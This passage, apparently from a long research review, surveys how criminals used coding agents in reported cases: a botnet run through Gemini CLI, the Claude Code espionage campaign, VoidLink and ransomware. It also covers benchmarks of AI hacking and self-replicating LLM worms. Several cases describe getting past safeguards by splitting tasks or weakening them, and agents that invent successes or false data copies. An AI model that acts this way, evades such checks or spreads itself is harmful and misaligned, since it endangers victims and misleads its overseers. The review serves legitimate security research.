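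Compagna (2026) presents a direct test of this in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. He works for Endor Labs, which sells security software and so benefits when customers worry about insecure code. Each task involves code from a real project that someone once had to repair because of a security flaw. The agent doesn't know about the flaw, but its instructions tell it to follow good security practice. One set of tests checks whether its code works, and a hidden set, taken from the original repair, checks whether the flaw is absent. Code counts as secure only if it also works.

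| Model and harness | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |

Nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's solutions worked but still had the flaw. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 14 percentage points on both results, and a larger share of its working code was secure. But that share is nearly the same for the three strongest models, even though they differ by more than 13 points in how often their code works, so better programming doesn't automatically bring better security.

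Endor Labs also removed solutions that the agents hadn't worked out themselves, for example because they had looked up the known fix or remembered it from training. It found 38 such cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Codex keeps the agent inside its own folder, which blocks most ways of looking up the answer, so the difference may be due to the harness as much as the models.

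Endor Labs tested agents only in places where human programmers had already introduced a security flaw. Most code on a website is less sensitive than that, so these figures don't mean that two thirds of all AI-written code is insecure. The test does show that telling agents to write secure code is not enough, but it can't show whether they are more or less careful than people in general, because people had made the mistake in every one of these places.

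Academic researchers without a security product to sell have found the same gap. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues also used tasks based on past security repairs. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 61% of cases and secure code in 10.5%, so about one working solution in six was secure. *BaxBench* (2025), by Vero and colleagues, is closer to building websites because models had to write the part of a web application that runs on the server. The best model got 62% of the programs to work, and the researchers successfully attacked about half of the working programs. The models in both studies are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and the secure share has clearly risen since the first study, but working code had many security flaws in all three tests.

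Developers can still fix a flaw in the first version before it does any harm. After the translation of Bun, Sumner's team went through 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and set up a program that feeds Bun random input around the clock. An AI model proposes a repair for each error this uncovers, and a person reviews the repair. A company with paying customers has good reason to do this work, but someone who asks an agent for a website and puts it online the same evening will probably skip it.

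## Have criminals had AI build and run their infrastructure?

Criminals have used AI to write malware and to run a botnet of eight computers. By the autumn of 2026, attackers were also breaking into organisations by giving AI agents a target and a one-line goal. None of the cases described here involves an AI that built a large botnet and ran it without people.

Nearly all of these cases come from companies that sell security products or AI models, and security companies benefit when customers worry about AI-driven attacks. But several of these companies obtained the attackers' own files and session logs, which are much better evidence than an outsider's guess about whether a person or an AI did the work.

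### Spies who used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

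People chose the targets and built a harness that divided each attack into small technical tasks for Claude sub-agents. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators presented the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to take.

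Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The company cites the number of requests, their peak rate of several per second, and patterns of activity, but doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage from these. The estimate covers work during the attacks, so it probably leaves out the time people spent building the harness.

Outsiders have little to check the account against, because Anthropic published no traces of the attack, such as server addresses or file fingerprints. Security firms usually publish these so that others can look for them in their own systems. Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude, so it would miss any work the group did by hand or with other tools.

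Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* went too far in calling the campaign a fully automated cyberattack, since Anthropic lists several points at which a person had to approve the next step. Axios also noted that Chinese hackers had kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States for years without AI's help. A handful of intrusions by a group of this kind therefore doesn't show that AI gave it a new ability. More likely, AI let it attack more targets at once with the same number of people.

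Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. This may not have ended the intrusions, because the group had apparently passed on its access to other teams.

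The campaign provides little evidence about AI building infrastructure, because the group relied mostly on existing open-source security tools and people had designed the system that connected them. In the next case, an AI built the infrastructure.

### VoidLink, malware written in about a week

VoidLink is a large piece of malware for Linux servers, with its own control server and more than 30 add-on modules. The security firm Check Point at first thought a team had spent months building it. Then its researchers found an open folder on the developer's server containing source code, planning documents and some of the developer's instructions to an AI. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that one person probably directed the project and that the AI wrote almost all of the malware.

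The work seems to have begun in late November 2025. The developer gave TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding agent, a description of the intended control system and a small existing code base. The agent turned these into a detailed specification and a work plan for three teams, then wrote the code step by step. By December 4, a week after the date of the oldest plan, the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines.

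The AI also wrote the planning documents, which describe a 30-week project, and the three teams never existed. Nobody with experience of such projects had estimated that it would take 30 weeks, so the documents don't show that AI made the work 30 times faster. The pace itself is believable, since 16 agents wrote Anthropic's C compiler, which is slightly larger, in two weeks.

Check Point's researchers also tried to repeat the process by giving the leaked specification to a model in the same programming tool. The resulting code resembled VoidLink in structure and content. So a model can write such a program from the specification, although the experiment can't show how often the real developer had to correct the model. Elastic, another security firm, later obtained source code for part of VoidLink and calls Check Point's evidence compelling in *Illuminating VoidLink*.

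In this way of working, the developer tests the code, joins the parts together and refines the specification after each stage. Check Point believes VoidLink's developer was experienced. This is a case of a skilled criminal using AI as a fast assistant, which doesn't count as AI building something "by itself" even under the looser definition.

Check Point found VoidLink while it was still in development and describes no victims. It says this was not a fully AI-orchestrated attack. It learned about the AI's role only because the developer had left a folder open. In a later review of early 2026, Check Point Research warned that more capable actors leave far fewer traces in open forums, which makes it hard to know how common such projects are.

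### A botnet in a dental clinic

The best evidence of an AI running a botnet is a set of more than 200 logs obtained by the security company TrendAI. They record sessions from March 19 to April 21, 2026, between a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself "bandcampro" and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The logs show what he typed and what the agent did, so TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* can describe the division of labour in more detail than Anthropic or Check Point could.

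The botnet consisted of eight computers, all in one dental clinic, and gave him access to the clinic's database. The four botnets that authorities acted against in the same month had more than three million devices in total.

He ran it by talking to the agent in Russian. He would ask which machines were online or what files were on a doctor's computer, and the agent sent the commands and reported the results. According to TrendAI, he never typed a command into the control program himself. At one point the agent suggested a use for an idle computer.

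On March 23 he moved the botnet to a new control server because firewalls and antivirus programs had started to block connections to the old one. He first had the agent summarise the existing setup in a two-page file, then opened a session with a single short instruction to study the move. The agent read a six-step guide, prepared the software, started it on a rented server and fixed several errors. The new server was running after six minutes.

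That figure made the headlines, but the botnet took much longer to work again. TrendAI's own timeline shows what happened:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | He gives the instruction |
| 12:48 | The new server is running |
| 14:20 | He returns from a break, and the agent reports that no infected computers have connected |
| 15:12 | The agent finds that traffic is still going to both servers and tells him to shut down the old one |
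| 15:22 | He does so, and the agent confirms that all the computers are back |

The move took two hours and 40 minutes. TrendAI writes that the repairs after the first six minutes took only ten minutes, but in its own timeline more than an hour passed between when the problem was discovered and when it was solved. The agent had apparently stopped once the server was running, without checking that the botnet worked, much as agents in *ProgramBench* stopped after passing a narrow check of their own. Still, the criminal did none of the diagnosis and only had to come back, ask the agent and switch off a server.

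#### How much of the work was his

TrendAI calculates that he contributed 11% of the text in the logs and the agent 89%. It also says the agent wrote twelve times as many words as he did, but those shares imply about eight times. The amount of text is a poor measure of work, because language models write a lot and a person can state a decision in a few words. TrendAI also credits the agent with 80% of the design, 90% of the troubleshooting, and all of the coding and execution of commands. It doesn't explain how it got the first two figures. The last is easier to accept, since a log records who ran each command.

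TrendAI calls the software simple and thinks an experienced developer could have written it in a day. It also argues that such an operation used to require someone with years of specialised experience. These claims are compatible because the one-day estimate applies only to someone who already has that experience. The agent is therefore much more useful to an unskilled criminal than to a skilled one, who would save little time by using it.

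It is less clear which of the two bandcampro was. TrendAI had earlier found that he kept an online community going for five years as part of a cryptocurrency fraud, so he was not new to crime. His old control server was already running when he planned the move four days into the logs. The logs are good evidence that an agent can rebuild and run a small botnet, but weaker evidence that a beginner could start one from nothing.

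Of the six parts of a botnet, the agent wrote the program on the infected computers and the one on the control server, and it did most of the upkeep. It could also prepare what was needed to infect another computer, but TrendAI doesn't explain how he first got into the clinic. He provided the server. TrendAI doesn't report that he made any money from the eight computers.

#### A refusal, and some failures

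In one session, the Russian cybercriminal asked Gemini for a program that would search a network by itself and infect as many computers as possible. Gemini refused, although he had weakened its safeguards with standing instructions. It replied that this crossed a line even on a test system, according to the machine translation from Russian in Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*. When he couldn't get around a refusal, he gave up and asked for something else.

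The safeguards were inconsistent, though. Several other times, the agent declined a request but then suggested how he could do the job by hand. This was also just one model, from a company that tries to prevent misuse. Someone who wanted self-spreading software could have asked another model or used existing code.

In the rest of the logs, the agent generated likely variants of people's old passwords, which its user used to get into a few websites as an administrator. The agent also worked out from a collection of stolen passwords how to approach a company's internal network, but that attempt failed because the session outgrew the context window and the agent lost track of what it was doing. Other sessions dealt with a plan to defraud elderly people in the United States and Canada by telephone. TrendAI reports no arrest.

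TrendAI is most worried about the instructions he left behind, because another criminal could give them to a capable agent and have a working control server within minutes. The jailbreak, the operating manual and the guide for moving servers are three text files that take up four printed pages in total. An agent could plausibly set up the software that quickly, but the criminal would still need infected computers and money for a server. He also still controlled the old server when he moved the botnet, whereas a criminal whose server had been seized by the police would not.

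### Ransomware that lost the key

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the criminal can demand money for the key. On July 1, 2026, the security company Sysdig described what it believes is the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026) gives the attacker that name and bases his account on more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker sent.

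The agent entered through a server with a known, unpatched flaw, collected passwords there and moved to another organisation's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases.

Clark never saw the agent's instructions and had to infer from its behaviour that no person was steering it. The code was full of comments explaining the reason for each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When a new administrator account didn't work, the attacker sent a specific 15-line correction 31 seconds later. The attacker also reacted sensibly to text that someone had planted for it to find. This is strong evidence that a language model wrote and sent the code during the attack, but it can't show how much a person had prepared. For example, the attacker already had the main password for the database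 server, and Clark doesn't know where it came from.

The program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could have paid and still not got the data back. A copy might conceivably survive in the agent's log of the session, but nothing suggests that the operator planned this. This is a bad mistake for a criminal, because victims stop paying once they hear that payment doesn't help.

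Clark can't tell whether the Bitcoin address in the ransom note came from the AI or its operator. The address is a standard example in documentation for programmers, so the model could easily have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in total, so the operator may have supplied it. The agent wrote in its comments that it had copied the data to a different server before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

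*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), a follow-up published on July 20, reports that the operator soon returned to the same entry server with better ransomware, which looked professional and targeted trained AI models and the data behind them. This version stores the key so that the operator can recover it. The email address for ransom negotiations was the same as before, so it was probably real, though the payment address may not have been. When the agent couldn't download the ransomware to its target, it wrote and corrected six scripts in under five and a half minutes to get it there another way.

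Clark doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the new ransomware, or how many files it encrypted. The second attack may have harmed nobody, because the planted text and the server still being open to attack after the first report suggest that Sysdig was using the server as a decoy.

### DeepSeek against 460 targets

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about another campaign because the attacker's agent exposed the attacker's entire home folder to the internet. The agent was only supposed to make some files available. Andy Piazza, a senior director at Unit 42, told IT Brew that his team could read the configuration files and the instructions given to the models.

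The operator, a Chinese speaker known as "knaithe", used the Chinese model DeepSeek in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent and sent it orders through Telegram. In a session from May 7, 2026, Unit 42 found no human input after the initial task. The agent downloaded a published attack on a program for building AI applications and found 84 installations. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings prevented the attack. The agent decided that the program wasn't worth more effort, compared ten other kinds of product and chose one with over 25,000 installations in China.

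The agent sampled about 100 of these, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The attack failed again because it needed a form that anyone could open without logging in. The agent identified this requirement only after it had found its targets. It then tried more than 50 others, without success.

Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets in the campaign, including those the operator attacked manually. Only the manual attacks succeeded. Through them, the operator took data from three organisations and could run commands on 11 other systems. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that Unit 42 also wrote that it could confirm only three successes in total.

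Unit 42 nevertheless considers autonomous attacks viable and argues that this one narrowly failed, since less careful settings would have let the agent in. It also says that the agent did hundreds of hours of human work in minutes, but choosing a product and checking the versions of 40 installations would hardly take a person that long. The logs do show that the agent gave up on a bad idea and found a better one without being told to, which the agents of 2023 rarely managed.

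The operator had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign.

### AI agents on infected machines

Hermes Agent turned up again in September 2026, this time in Carbonato, a botnet that the security firm ThreatDown found. Carbonato infects servers that their owners have left open without a password. It installs the agent on every machine it takes over, according to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026). The operators, who are probably in Costa Rica, send the agent a task, a model writes the commands, and the agent runs them and reports back.

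An ordinary script, not the AI, spreads the botnet by looking for more open servers nearby every five minutes. Carbonato therefore has the self-spreading part that Gemini refused to write for bandcampro, and it needed no AI for it. The agents make the infected machines easier to use, but people still decide what to do with them.

The security company Symantec discovered a more ambitious design over the summer by running a decoy that looked like an AI model without password protection. Criminals look for such models to use at the owner's expense. One group connected its attack software to the decoy and sent the complete instructions, expecting a model to carry them out, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

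The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. It had about 74 tools, including ones for finding targets, breaking into websites, stealing databases and controlling a botnet. It was supposed to install software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers, and to look for more unprotected AI models to run on. On paper, these tools and instructions cover nearly everything a botnet needs, including income and free computing power.

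But Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy didn't run any of the tools, so Symantec knows what the operators wanted the agent to do but has no record of the agent doing it. The limit of 100,000 steps doesn't show that the agent ever took that many. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were general searches and attempts to use stolen keys, and they can't all have come from this group. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* adds that Symantec doesn't give the number of attackers or successful break-ins.

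### Break-ins from a one-line goal

Several reports from November 2026 indicate that AI agents working on their own have achieved more against real targets than earlier evidence suggested. Until that autumn, it was reasonable to say they had achieved little.

Cairn is an open-source harness for security testing. After every action, it records what the model has established, and the model uses that record to choose the next action. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports Unit 42's finding that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn in August and September for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. The attackers broke into or took data from ten of them. They often typed little more than the organisation's web address and a one-line goal. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

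The victims included a semiconductor company, an industry standards body and an American teachers' union, where Cairn's log records access to data on more than a million members. An agent's log of its own work deserves some caution, since Claude invented some of its successes in the espionage campaign. But Unit 42 also describes concrete damage. For example, the attackers overwrote one of the standards body's ballot documents.

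Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran all this, probably to gather intelligence for China. The agents used only known kinds of weakness, such as poor passwords and old flaws. The attackers helped them by adding their own collection of attack skills to Cairn and, for one target, providing network addresses and shared passwords in advance. The models, which came from the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek, did not refuse.

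The difference between no successes in May and ten victims by September doesn't establish a trend, because the harness, targets and operators were also different, and Cairn's operators could try again with a stronger DeepSeek model when a cheaper one failed. Even so, the May result no longer describes what agents can do.

Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes a case, found by Amazon's security researchers, in which agents worked even more independently. From September 8, an operator with apparent links to China gave agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain control of a machine. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a single server without getting in. They collected about 80 usernames from public web pages and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and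 passwords, which also failed. Then they discovered a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. About 11 minutes after first looking at the program's interface, they could place files on the server, and they later took full control of it.

A person who fails for most of a day may well give up, but an operator can run an agent for another day for only the price of the tokens. The operator stepped in for one session, to give the agents a way into a second university's network and point them at other machines there. Apart from that session, the attack nearly meets the looser definition of acting alone, in which a person provides the goal and does no skilled work afterwards. However, this was a break-in, and nobody had asked the agents to recruit thousands of machines, keep control of them and earn money from them.

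Other attackers were after money. The firm Gambit Security reconstructed a campaign against online retailers. The attacker used Cairn and two other AI harnesses, broke into at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 records of unexpired payment cards. Another firm, NorForge, found over 20 Cairn control panels open to the internet. The largest of the three groups behind them had set up more than 1,100 attack projects, but that figure counts attempts, not successful break-ins.

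The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which has no product to sell, also reports incidents involving such harnesses. In guidance quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), it says that by November 2026 it had responded to numerous incidents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It gives no total and doesn't say how many of the attacks succeeded.

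### The cases compared

Many of these cases came to light because someone was careless. VoidLink's developer left a folder open, knaithe's agent published its operator's files, and the operator in Amazon's case ran Cairn without a password. Careful criminals are probably missing from the record, so criminals may use AI more than these cases suggest. But security firms choose which cases to publish, and they have little reason to write about an agent that fails and leaves no trace, so failed attempts may be missing too.

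The table orders the cases from least to most autonomous, judged by how much a person had to do once the work had begun. More autonomy didn't reliably mean more harm. The agent with the widest permissions has no confirmed victims, while the spies who approved every important step got into several organisations. JADEPUFFER's position is uncertain because nobody outside the operation knows what its operator did.

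| Case | Autonomy | Scale | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonato, 2026 | Low: people set each task, and an ordinary script spreads the botnet | Unknown number of servers | Control of infected servers |
| VoidLink, late 2025 | Low to medium: an AI wrote the code under a developer's direction | One program of over 88,000 lines | No known victims |
| bandcampro, spring 2026 | Medium: a person set each task, and the agent did nearly all the technical work | Eight computers in one clinic | Access to the clinic's database |
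| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Medium to high: 80 to 90% of tactical work, with human approval of important steps | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions |
| Cairn, Unit 42's case, summer 2026 | High: often a one-line goal, with some preparation by people | At least 19 organisations | Access or stolen data at ten |
| Cairn, Amazon's case, September 2026 | High: a list of targets and a goal, then one known intervention | Universities in East Asia | Control of a server at one university, and probably at another |
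| DeepSeek, autonomous session, May 2026 | High: no known input after the first task | Part of a campaign against over 460 targets | None from the autonomous part |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack, 2026 | Apparently high: no sign of a person during the attack | One database server, reached through another server | 1,342 records encrypted and databases deleted |
| Symantec's captured agent, summer 2026 | Highest by design: up to 100,000 steps without approval | Unknown | No known count of victims |

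## How far can AI break into systems and spread without help?

In the criminal cases, outsiders often couldn't tell how much people had prepared in advance, but researchers running an experiment know exactly what they gave the agent. Under test conditions, AI agents have attacked small corporate networks from start to finish, and a worm (malware that copies itself from one machine to the next) driven by a language model spread through most of a simulated network within a week. But those networks contained planted weaknesses and had no defenders. No AI in the experiments described here broke into cheap household devices that nobody had prepared and then ran on them, as a self-sufficient AI botnet would have to.

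### Single hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses two kinds of hacking test. In narrow tasks, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system, such as a web application. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an attack takes many linked steps.

For the narrow tasks, AISI calculates a time horizon based on how long tasks take humans, much as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses estimates for the rest.

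In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI can't yet say whether they mark a new, faster trend. AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period, so hacking skill seems to have grown at about the same pace as programming skill.

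AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. The limit is low for current models and makes them look weaker than they are. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Like METR, AISI no longer has tasks long enough to measure the best models, so exact horizons for these two mean little.

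AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on tasks AISI classes as expert-level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI's main cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network in which the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

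GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. In tests published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With only 10 attempts each, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. The tests therefore don't establish which of the two is better, but both got much further than GPT-4o.

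The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. No model had completed it until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps within a range were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 98.4% chance of success at each step to have a 60% chance of finishing The Last Ones, but only 84% at each step to have a 30% chance of finishing Cooling Tower. The steps in Cooling Tower must therefore be much harder on average, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty.

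Performance depends on the token budget as well as the model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that each tenfold increase in tokens improves performance by about the same amount, and it found no plateau. AISI's later runs used up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a newer model, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so an attempt of that length would cost on the order of $1,000. That is little compared with 20 hours of an expert's time plus the time needed to find one willing to commit a crime.

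Both ranges are small networks without defenders, and the agent starts with access to a machine inside. A failed attempt therefore wastes only tokens, and the agent can try again. An agent with a 60% chance per attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. On a defended network, the first failure might alert someone who closes the way in before the agent can try again. AISI acknowledges that its results don't show how these abilities carry over to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its ranges.

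### Turning a known flaw into a working attack

A botnet usually needs an exploit to get onto new devices. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do what the attacker wants. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two collections of problems that measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw, choose a victim or do anything after the exploit works.

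| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

OpenAI added the newer flaws because a model may have seen older ones, and perhaps their exploits, in its training data. The set contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model succeeds if it makes the browser run code of the attacker's choice. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because its number of turns was limited, and it reached 11.5% with looser limits. The newer model's lead on this test is therefore about threefold, rather than the sevenfold lead in the table.

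GPT-6 Astra's score may have dropped from 100% to 39% because it had memorised the older exploits, but the 20 newer flaws may also be harder, and some may not allow a full exploit at all. Either way, 39% is the better guide to what the model can do with a newly published flaw. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which went beyond the task. On a test of understanding compiled programs without their source code, it solved 88% of the problems at the first attempt. That skill would be useful against devices whose makers don't publish their source code.

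OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. The public version refuses to write exploits even as a demonstration, so the scores measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. No company controls access to open-weight models, though they are some months behind the leading models. An attacker who wants a botnet may also need much less than an exploit for Chrome, which many experts check for flaws. Household devices are typically far less secure, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

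### Copying a model to another machine

An AI replicates itself when it copies its program, and usually the parameters of its model, to another place and starts the copy there. AISI built an early benchmark that tested parts of this process separately, and the models of the time couldn't do all of them.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves. Each copy included the model's full parameters, so it could keep running on a local network without an internet connection. But the test didn't require the AI to break into anything. Copying large files and starting a program is ordinary work for a system administrator, and coding agents have become good at it.

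Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could both break in and spread in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain passwords, and then install a model and a harness on the machine it had entered. The researchers had planted the flaws but didn't tell the agent what they were. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. According to The Decoder, the best success rate a year earlier was 6%.

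Only the Qwen models copied their own parameters, although Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes all the models as doing so. The two commercial models installed a copy of Qwen, so a weaker model would have had to continue after the first break-in. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can start a chain of break-ins, while the 33% is closer to how well the chain would keep going.

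In one run, Qwen3.6-27B moved from a machine in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful hop. The experiment doesn't support a forecast of continued spread at that pace. If every copy made another every 50 minutes, there would be more than three million after 18 hours, about as many as the devices in the four botnets that police acted against in March 2026. But each copy in the experiment ran on a powerful graphics processor (GPU) of the kind found in data centres, and the supply of machines with such processors is limited. The researchers had also prepared a weakness for the model to exploit on every machine.

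Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to soft jelly. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up only 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and compression can reduce this to about 14. Even so, a company that monitors its network at all could notice transfers of that size.

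### A worm that works out its own attacks

Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading once people have repaired the flaws they use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could instead devise an attack for each machine it reaches. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU, without training it further.

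The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. On each machine, the worm had to find a weakness, use it to gain administrator access, and then install and start a copy of itself. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to a model on a machine that had one. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

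On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the 33-machine network. The paper also reports that the worm took control of 73.8% of the machines. That seems to be a mistake, because 23.1 out of 33 is 70%, while 73.8% is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses.

Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. Most failures came from faulty code, even though the agent had usually chosen a suitable attack. Other copies could try the same machine again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But after a week, the copies had still not taken over 30% of the machines, so some were probably much harder for this model than others, as with METR's tasks.

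#### What the worm got from its makers

Guan and colleagues made the network as easy as possible to spread through. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and the network had no antivirus program, active firewall or system for detecting intruders. They say the results don't show whether the worm could find rare weak spots in a well-protected network.

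The harness also helped the model by giving it guidance on attack techniques when they became relevant, looking up known flaws in a database and keeping track of passwords the worm had found. When the model had to install itself without special tools, it kept making errors. The researchers therefore wrote installation tools, and with these the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. The model still had to solve problems when a tool failed, but the worm's ability to replicate depended partly on the researchers' programming skill. Guan and colleagues conclude that the harness limits what such a worm can do more than the model does.

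In the main runs, the copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so they also didn't have to set up a language model on the machines they took over. A separate test with real GPUs attached to the machines included this step, and the worm completed the whole installation in 22 of 32 attempts.

#### New flaws and slow growth

Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It relied on published information about the flaws, including exploit instructions for two of them, rather than discovering them itself, but it could use this new information without anyone rewriting its code. KimWolf's spread slowed after a security firm published the weakness behind it, and an adaptive worm might recover by switching to another published flaw. This ability to adapt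 is the strongest reason in the experiment to think that AI would change how botnets behave.

The worm was slow, however. It needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. The 2017 WannaCry worm, which used a fixed attack, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Faster hardware and better models would shorten the time, but for now a defender who is watching would have days to react.

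Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because the remaining copies continue when some machines drop out. That holds only while at least one GPU is left. Five of the 33 machines in the network counted as having a GPU, and if defenders removed all five, along with the attacker's own, the other copies couldn't plan further attacks. A botnet made of cameras and routers would normally have no GPUs.

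### Small models on television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic's William Zhou and Daniel Freeman studied whether such a botnet could do without data-centre hardware. They report that a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), says the researchers used 15 cheap Android television boxes with four gigabytes of memory each.

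Memory is the main constraint on devices like these. A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 15 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. It would fill at least four such devices, and more in practice, because each device also needs memory for its own software. Devices that share a model have to exchange data for every word it produces, which is slow.

The researchers divided replication into scanning the network, gaining access, installing the model and spreading further. They concentrated on installation because an AI worm would have to handle devices it had never seen. In a simplified test of all four stages, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight test machines in four of five runs. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

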